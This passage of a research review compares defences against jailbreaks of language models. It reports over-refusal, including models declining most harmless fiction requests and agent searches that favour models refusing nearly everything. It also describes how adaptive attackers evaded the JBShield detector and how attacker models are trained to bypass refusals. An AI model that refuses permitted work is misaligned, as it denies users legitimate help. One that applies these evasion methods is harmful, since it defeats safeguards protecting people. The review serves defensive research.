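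Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, repeated the test with a stronger adaptive attacker who had full access to the model and the defence. Attacks designed only to suppress refusal got past the detector at most 6.1% of the time. When the attacker also targeted the detector, the success rate averaged 46.2% across five settings and reached 53.4%. These percentages exclude requests where the search found no candidate prompt. If those are counted as failures, the attack succeeded on 47 of 100 requests in the strongest setting.

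The component that adjusts activations helped, but attacks still succeeded 23.5% to 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating the detector with more or fewer examples did not fix the problem. JBShield flags a prompt only when two scores are both high, so an attacker has to lower only one of them to avoid detection.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that measures how closely the activations match the refusal direction at three layers for each of the prompt's last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It flags the prompt if these numbers are unlike those of ordinary harmless requests and also unlike those of plain harmful ones. The detector needs no examples of attacks. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flags about 5% of ordinary prompts.

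The new detector caught all 164 prompts from the attack that broke JBShield, but its design was based on that attack. Nine other kinds of attack are a better test of generalization. The detector caught every prompt from five of them and 96% from a sixth. It caught 88% of GCG prompts, 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts. JBShield did better on those three, but it had the advantage of being calibrated on examples of each attack.

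When the attacker targeted the new detector, the best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps. To look harmless, a prompt has to produce activations typical of harmless requests at several layers, and Derya and Sunar argue that this conflicts with suppressing refusal. The result is encouraging, but it covers one model and attacks designed by the people who built the defence. The search also stopped after 600 steps, and most attempts used most of them, so a longer search might succeed more often.

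The detector's 5% false-alarm rate was measured on ordinary requests, not on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so its over-refusal rate could be much higher on a test such as XSTest.

### Does the training method change what needs repair?

How well an internal repair works may also depend on how the model learned to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen and colleagues compared the circuits, or sets of components, that produce refusal after three kinds of safety training, each applied to base models. They tested the trained models on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset.

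| Model | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5 / 6.0 | 47.8 / 59.6 | 45.3 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1 / 0.4 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 / 17.2 | 35.3 / 62.4 | 36.6 / 24.0 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

*Attack success rate, then refusals of harmless XSTest requests, in percent.*

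Preference training made all three models more resistant to the disguised requests than the other methods did, but it also made them refuse about a third of harmless XSTest requests. Training with written reasoning caused less over-refusal than the other two methods on Gemma and Qwen. Preference training used 11,179 prompts while the other methods used 20,000, so the comparison is less controlled than Nguyen and colleagues suggest, and differences in data could explain some of the results.

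The researchers used activation patching to find which components mattered. In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning, and it worked against refusal. After training with written reasoning, an MLP near the end of the model mattered most, and preference training spread the effect over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs mattered most after every training method. Across all three models, the refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning.

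The broad pattern is more reliable than the details. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the ranking of Gemma's components changed a lot for two of the three training methods, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.39. Two runs of the same Gemma model also gave different refusal decisions on 7% of harmless prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that good safety training should meet three criteria. Refusal should be spread across components, strengthening it should not damage other abilities, and small local edits should be able to correct it. They report that no method met all three, and call this a trilemma. The term suggests that the criteria conflict, but results from nine trained models can't establish that. They also set no thresholds for meeting the criteria, and one of their objections to training with reasoning is that it makes the model more expensive to run, which isn't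 one of the three.

Adding the refusal direction quickly destroyed Llama's score on general knowledge questions but left Gemma's stable. An intervention that works on one model can therefore damage another. Llama's scores were already poor before the intervention, at 28.5% to 35.5% on questions where guessing would give 25%.

The findings by Nguyen and colleagues are a reason to recalculate the diagnosis for each model, as Yu and colleagues, Coalson and Hong, and Chua and colleagues do in their repairs. Nguyen and colleagues did not apply any of those repairs, so their findings don't show how well the repairs would work after different kinds of safety training.

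### Which gains survive harder attacks?

The evidence for each repair depends on whether researchers used new attacks, reran old ones or designed an attack against the repair.

| Repair | Held-out attacks | Search rerun on repaired model | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal feature adversarial training (Yu and colleagues) | None fully held out | Apparently yes: GCG 12–17%, PAIR 9–22% | No prompt attack aimed at the repair |
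| Fail-closed alignment (Coalson and Hong) | Random changes 12–14%; prefilled answers up to 87.5% | GCG 1–10%, PAIR 0–4% | No prompt attack aimed at the backups |
| HARC (Chua and colleagues) | Harm scores of 0.00–0.10 | No, fixed prompts | Not tested |
| JBShield, retested by Derya and Sunar | Not part of the retest | Suppressing refusal alone: 1–6% | 41–53% |
| Replacement detector (Derya and Sunar) | Caught 58–100% of prompts, depending on attack | Attack that broke JBShield: 0% | 7% |

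*Results after repair. Percentages are attack success rates unless marked otherwise.*

Fail-closed alignment has the best evidence against attacks that search for new prompts, and it also made held-out attacks that use random changes less successful. Its protection against prefilled answers depends heavily on the model. HARC generalized well to two new kinds of attack, but those tests used fixed collections of prompts, and a search that adapts to the repaired model might find prompts they missed.

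The original tests of the three training repairs didn't include an adaptive attack. Rerunning GCG is a weaker test, because GCG still optimizes for an agreeable opening and doesn't account for the backup directions or HARC's link between harm and refusal. JBShield shows how much adapting the attack can matter, but its result doesn't apply directly to models repaired by training. The attack on JBShield had to get one score below a known threshold, and a repaired model has no separate detector to evade.

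Derya and Sunar's detector is the only one of these defences that held up against an attack designed to defeat it, but it missed 42% of ordinary PAIR prompts. Resistance to an adaptive version of one attack therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to a different attack, even one that wasn't designed to evade the defence.

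## Does broader safety training generalize better than targeted repair?

A defence that resists an attack aimed at it can still miss ordinary attacks, as Derya and Sunar's detector did. A developer could try to avoid such gaps by training against many kinds of attack at once, or by changing how a model learns about safety in the first place. These broader methods stop many attacks that were absent from training. But one of them made a model refuse more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest, and researchers tested several others only on ordinary requests, which reveal little about over-refusal.

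### Training against attacks that a model discovers

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained one language model to attack another. They gave the attacker no examples of known jailbreak attacks. It reworded harmful requests, and reinforcement learning gave each rewording

reward = bypass × intent.

The bypass score is zero if the target refuses and otherwise measures how specific and convincing its answer is. The intent score measures how fully the answer satisfies the original request. Multiplying the two stops the attacker from getting a high reward by making the request harmless. A rewording that scores 0.9 for bypass but 0.1 for intent gets a reward of only 0.09.

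They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the rewordings that had worked. The training data also included plain harmful requests and harmless ones, but none of the five attacks in the next table.

| Held-out attack | BeaverTails requests | JailbreakBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.63 → 0.45 | 0.71 → 0.57 |
| TAP | 0.58 → 0.31 | 0.50 → 0.23 |
| AutoDAN | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.51 → 0.13 |
| Persuasive rewording | 0.47 → 0.24 | 0.65 → 0.30 |
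| Translation into languages with little training data | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.12 |

*Average harm score from 0 to 1, before and after training.*

The average score fell by 43.2%. PAIR, which rewrites its prompts in response to refusals, lost much less strength than the other attacks that reword requests. Translation was already weak and became slightly stronger on one set of requests. These attacks were new to the model, but it had already seen some of their features, including personas and fictional scenes, which the attacker had discovered by itself. Markasserithodi and colleagues credit the broad protection to such shared features, which translation lacks.

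To test whether the variety of attacks mattered, the researchers repeated the training with prompts from PAIR alone. The average score then fell by only 28.6%. That average includes PAIR, so the drop on unfamiliar attacks was even smaller. A varied set of attacks therefore worked better than a single family. The comparison doesn't show that discovered attacks are better than a mixture of known ones, because nobody trained a model on such a mixture.

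The training also made the model refuse many harmless requests. It answered all 100 ordinary instructions in one test, but only 44.4% of 250 harmless XSTest requests. Chua and colleagues had found that the original Llama-3.1-8B refuses about 11% of that benchmark. The trained model answered 68% of the questions about historical events and 8% of those set in games or fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

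Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the model's refusal of most harmless fiction requests as a tradeoff for blocking the most common style of attack. But handwritten roleplay prompts, which present harmful requests as fiction, still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

Training on varied attacks doesn't always help. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects a few attention heads and adjusts their strength. The researchers trained it on different kinds of harmful examples.

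| Harmful examples used in training | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4 | 10.3 |
| Handwritten attacks only | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| GCG suffixes only | 97.2 | 11.4 |
| All three | 96.6 | 10.1 |

*All figures in percent.*

Training on plain requests alone worked about as well as training on all three kinds. Perhaps the defence mainly strengthens a response to harm that the model already has, and plain requests would be enough to locate that response. The result is an average, which can hide one family of attacks that still works, so it is weaker evidence than a full breakdown by attack.

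### Learning a new attack from one example

Instead of trying to anticipate every attack, a developer can wait for new ones and respond quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on GPT-4o and two smaller models, all now old. They didn't retrain the models. They trained a classifier that screens each prompt before the model reads it:

1. Collect one successful example of each of six kinds of attack.
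2. Have a language model write 1,000 imitations of each, covering other harmful requests.
3. Train the classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests.
4. Set its threshold so that the overall refusal rate stays the same.

Attack success fell by 99.6% on new prompts of the same kinds and by 93.6% on variants that the classifier was not trained on. For example, the classifier was trained on requests written in a Caesar cipher or as character codes, then tested on requests in Morse code. Without the imitations, the average attack success rate across both tests was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000.

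Peng and colleagues also tried filtering prompts with text-matching rules written by a language model. The rules were nearly as good on the original attacks but lost much more of their effect on the variants. A repair can therefore work well on the attack that prompted it and still depend on superficial details of that attack.

Every variant belonged to one of the six known kinds of attack, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a new kind appears. Some evidence comes from *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which reports that LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used safety classifier, blocked 72% of plainly unsafe prompts but did substantially worse when the same prompts came in Base64, in computer code or in a handwritten template.

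Newer systems therefore keep updating the classifier. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs a classifier with an attacker that keeps developing new methods, and reports that the classifier caught 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine benchmarks. That figure doesn't measure false alarms. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier in commercial use that monitors live traffic and starts an update whenever it confirms a new kind of attack or category of harm.

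With this approach, some attacks will succeed before the update arrives. Peng and colleagues point out that it suits cases where each failure does little damage but is inadequate where one harmful answer could be disastrous. They also warn that attackers who know how the system responds might design attacks around it.

A classifier doesn't fix the weakness in the model itself, so the model is no safer against attacks that get past the classifier. Anyone who runs an open model can also leave the classifier out. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a system's resistance comes from a classifier and how much from safety training. Timm and colleagues could not separate the two in Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the systems that best resisted their attacks.

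### Keeping harmful knowledge out of the model

A model that never learned anything harmful could not reveal it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Beyond Safe Data* by training a small model on texts about invented drugs, which let them control all of its training data. Some texts stated what a drug does, while others started with an effect and named a drug that causes it. Only going from a harmful effect to a drug counted as unsafe, since a patient may have good reason to ask about a drug's side effects.

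Even after every unsafe text was removed from its training data, the model named a harmful drug 30.6% of the time when its answer was prefilled. The data still described what each drug does, and harmless examples had taught the model how to get from an effect to a drug, so it could combine the two. Rewriting the unsafe texts to describe the effects as dangerous worked no better, with the attack succeeding 43.0% of the time.

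Removing every mention of a harmful effect stopped nearly all attacks but lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of that loss was inevitable because some of those questions were about harmful side effects, which the model had never read about.

The problem is unusually easy to see in the invented world because one simple reversal turns safe knowledge into unsafe knowledge. Real harmful tasks can require many facts and steps, and filtering might work better when a model can't easily reconstruct what is missing. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't judge what a model will be able to do by checking each training text separately.

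### Safety labels from pretraining onwards

Li and colleagues propose teaching the model to monitor its own text. They divided 100 billion tokens of ordinary web text into passages of up to 100 words and used a small classifier to add a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each one. They ended the text after an unsafe label. They also added similar labels to the fine-tuning data. The finished model labels its own answer as it writes and stops when it produces an unsafe label.

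They trained versions with 1.7 billion parameters that had labels at different stages.

| Stage with safety labels | Prefilled answers | GCG, DirectHarm4 requests | GCG, AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 22.4 | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Both | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

*Harmful answers in percent.*

Labels in pretraining did not help by themselves, but they made a real difference when fine-tuning preserved the habit of labelling. Labels in fine-tuning alone produced 82% of the improvement against prefilled answers. The model with both kinds of label also recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the model with labels only in fine-tuning.

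The fine-tuning data included examples of recovering from a harmful opening, as in Qi and colleagues' repair, so prefilled answers were not entirely new to the model. GCG is the better test of an attack the model wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues report only one attack that tries to force a safe label, which was in the artificial world and succeeded 7.6% of the time.

The labelled model gave helpful answers to 96.0% of 300 ordinary instructions, slightly more than the 93.7% for the model without labels. SafeLM, an earlier model built on filtered and rewritten data, did so for 88.7%. SafeLM refused, for example, to plan a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare. Over-refusal could be worse on a test such as XSTest.

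Starting safety training early did not make safety permanent. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmful answers, it gave harmful answers to 7.0% of test requests if they mixed in a small amount of its original fine-tuning data and prompted it to begin with a label. A company could take these precautions if it controlled the fine-tuning. Without them, the rate was 79.5%. Even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate from 0% to 20.8%.

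### Reasoning about a policy before answering

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so they can first consider whether to answer at all. OpenAI's method for training them to do this is called deliberative alignment. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026), the model first learns from examples to recall a written safety policy and reason about how it applies, then goes through reinforcement learning with a judge model that takes safety into account.

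In principle, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a safety policy before answering, should generalize better than learning which requests to refuse, because one policy can cover requests that look nothing alike. It only helps if the reasoning affects the decision. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether it does on four open models, of which only gpt-oss-20b had been through deliberative alignment. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests and added 500 more borderline ones for this test, because gpt-oss-20b refused so many of the originals. For each request, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning and then five answers from each piece.

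They scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance and used the standard deviation to measure how much the scores varied. If the prompt determines whether the model complies, all 25 answers to a request should get similar scores. If the reasoning determines it, answers generated from the same piece of reasoning should get similar scores even when the 25 as a whole do not.

| Model | Average score | Variation with the prompt fixed | Variation with the reasoning also fixed |
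|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

*Variation is the average standard deviation, which can be at most 0.5.*

For gpt-oss-20b, the prompt alone determined most decisions, and the reasoning determined almost all the rest. Holding the reasoning constant reduced variation in the decisions by 93%.

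The smaller falls in the other models, between 38% and 49%, are harder to interpret because chance alone can produce a larger one. If 24 of the 25 answers are refusals and one complies by chance, the standard deviation of all 25 is 0.196. Within the groups of five, it is 0.4 for the group with the compliant answer and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.08. The standard deviation therefore falls by 59%, even though the reasoning made no difference.

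Individual requests provide better evidence. For a request about identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten answers from each of five pieces of reasoning by the DeepSeek Llama model. All ten answers were refusals for three of the pieces and fully compliant for the other two.

In that model, the first sentence of the reasoning was often decisive. The average score over 15 attempts was 0.00 when that sentence noted that someone had asked for help with the crime, and 0.98 when it treated the crime as a problem for the model to work out. The same sentences had similar effects on the DeepSeek Qwen model. Both models had learned by imitating the reasoning of a larger one, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that they may have learned the form of deliberation without its function. In gpt-oss-20b, the decision formed more gradually.

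Safety training can therefore be shallow even in a model that reasons, depending on the first sentence of the reasoning instead of the first words of the answer. However, reasoning made refusal harder to remove by changing the model's internals. Removing a refusal direction raised compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in models that don't reason, and it typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

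Yamaguchi and colleagues used plain requests, so they didn't test whether reasoning stops held-out attacks. Struppek and colleagues tested prefilled answers, and Nguyen and colleagues compared training methods. Both sets of results suggest that reasoning gives only partial protection.

### Letting AI agents search for a repair

Researchers can also automate the search for a repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For up to 48 hours, five agents worked in parallel on each of ten kinds of failure, one of which was answering harmful requests under a jailbreak attack. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a small model, saw the scores and tried again.

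For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new result − old result) / (1 − old result).

If a model resists 60% of attacks before training and 90% afterwards, training has closed 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, of the gap to full resistance. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, so a repair that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. For example, shares of 0.75, 0.75 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.

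The jailbreak benchmarks covered an optimized suffix, a roleplay persona and rewording. The best method also improved results on a held-out benchmark with an unfamiliar family of attacks. The best methods for the other nine failures improved held-out results too. The jailbreak method also reduced general ability. Scores for following precise instructions fell by about 10 to 12 points, which was within the margin of error Chen and colleagues allowed.

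They then removed the variety by giving each of three eight-agent teams a single jailbreak benchmark to work on. The typical agent's best method achieved 24% to 79% of the possible improvement on its own benchmark. On benchmarks a team had not seen, its winning method changed results by less than 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The single benchmarks also rewarded over-refusal. On HarmBench, methods that failed a separate check for over-refusal achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. One of the methods that failed left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests, while the check required 58%. Without that check, the search would have favoured models that refuse nearly everything.

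These results are stronger evidence for the value of broad measurement than for the value of a precise diagnosis. Chen and colleagues call the failures well characterized because benchmarks can measure them. The agents' instructions described the behaviour to fix but not its mechanism. The agents did learn of earlier diagnoses from the literature, and their jailbreak methods combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified. In single runs on another failure, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), agents achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement with a literature review and 20.7% without one. Chen and colleagues don't report the same test for jailbreak attacks, so the experiment can't show how much the diagnosis of refusal contributed. Over seven runs of each kind on the jailbreak task, teams that started without a human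 researcher's idea for a repair did at least as well as teams that started with one.

The approach may also work on much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. The score combines all ten failures, so it doesn't separately measure how well the model resisted jailbreak attacks.

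An automated search can only improve what its tests measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research depends on judgments that are hard to check, and that people and AI agents could miss the same systematic errors and become falsely confident. It is fairly easy to check how many attacks succeed on a benchmark, but harder to check whether the benchmark represents the attacks that people will invent next. The single-benchmark teams show how much a repair can improve scores on the wrong measure.
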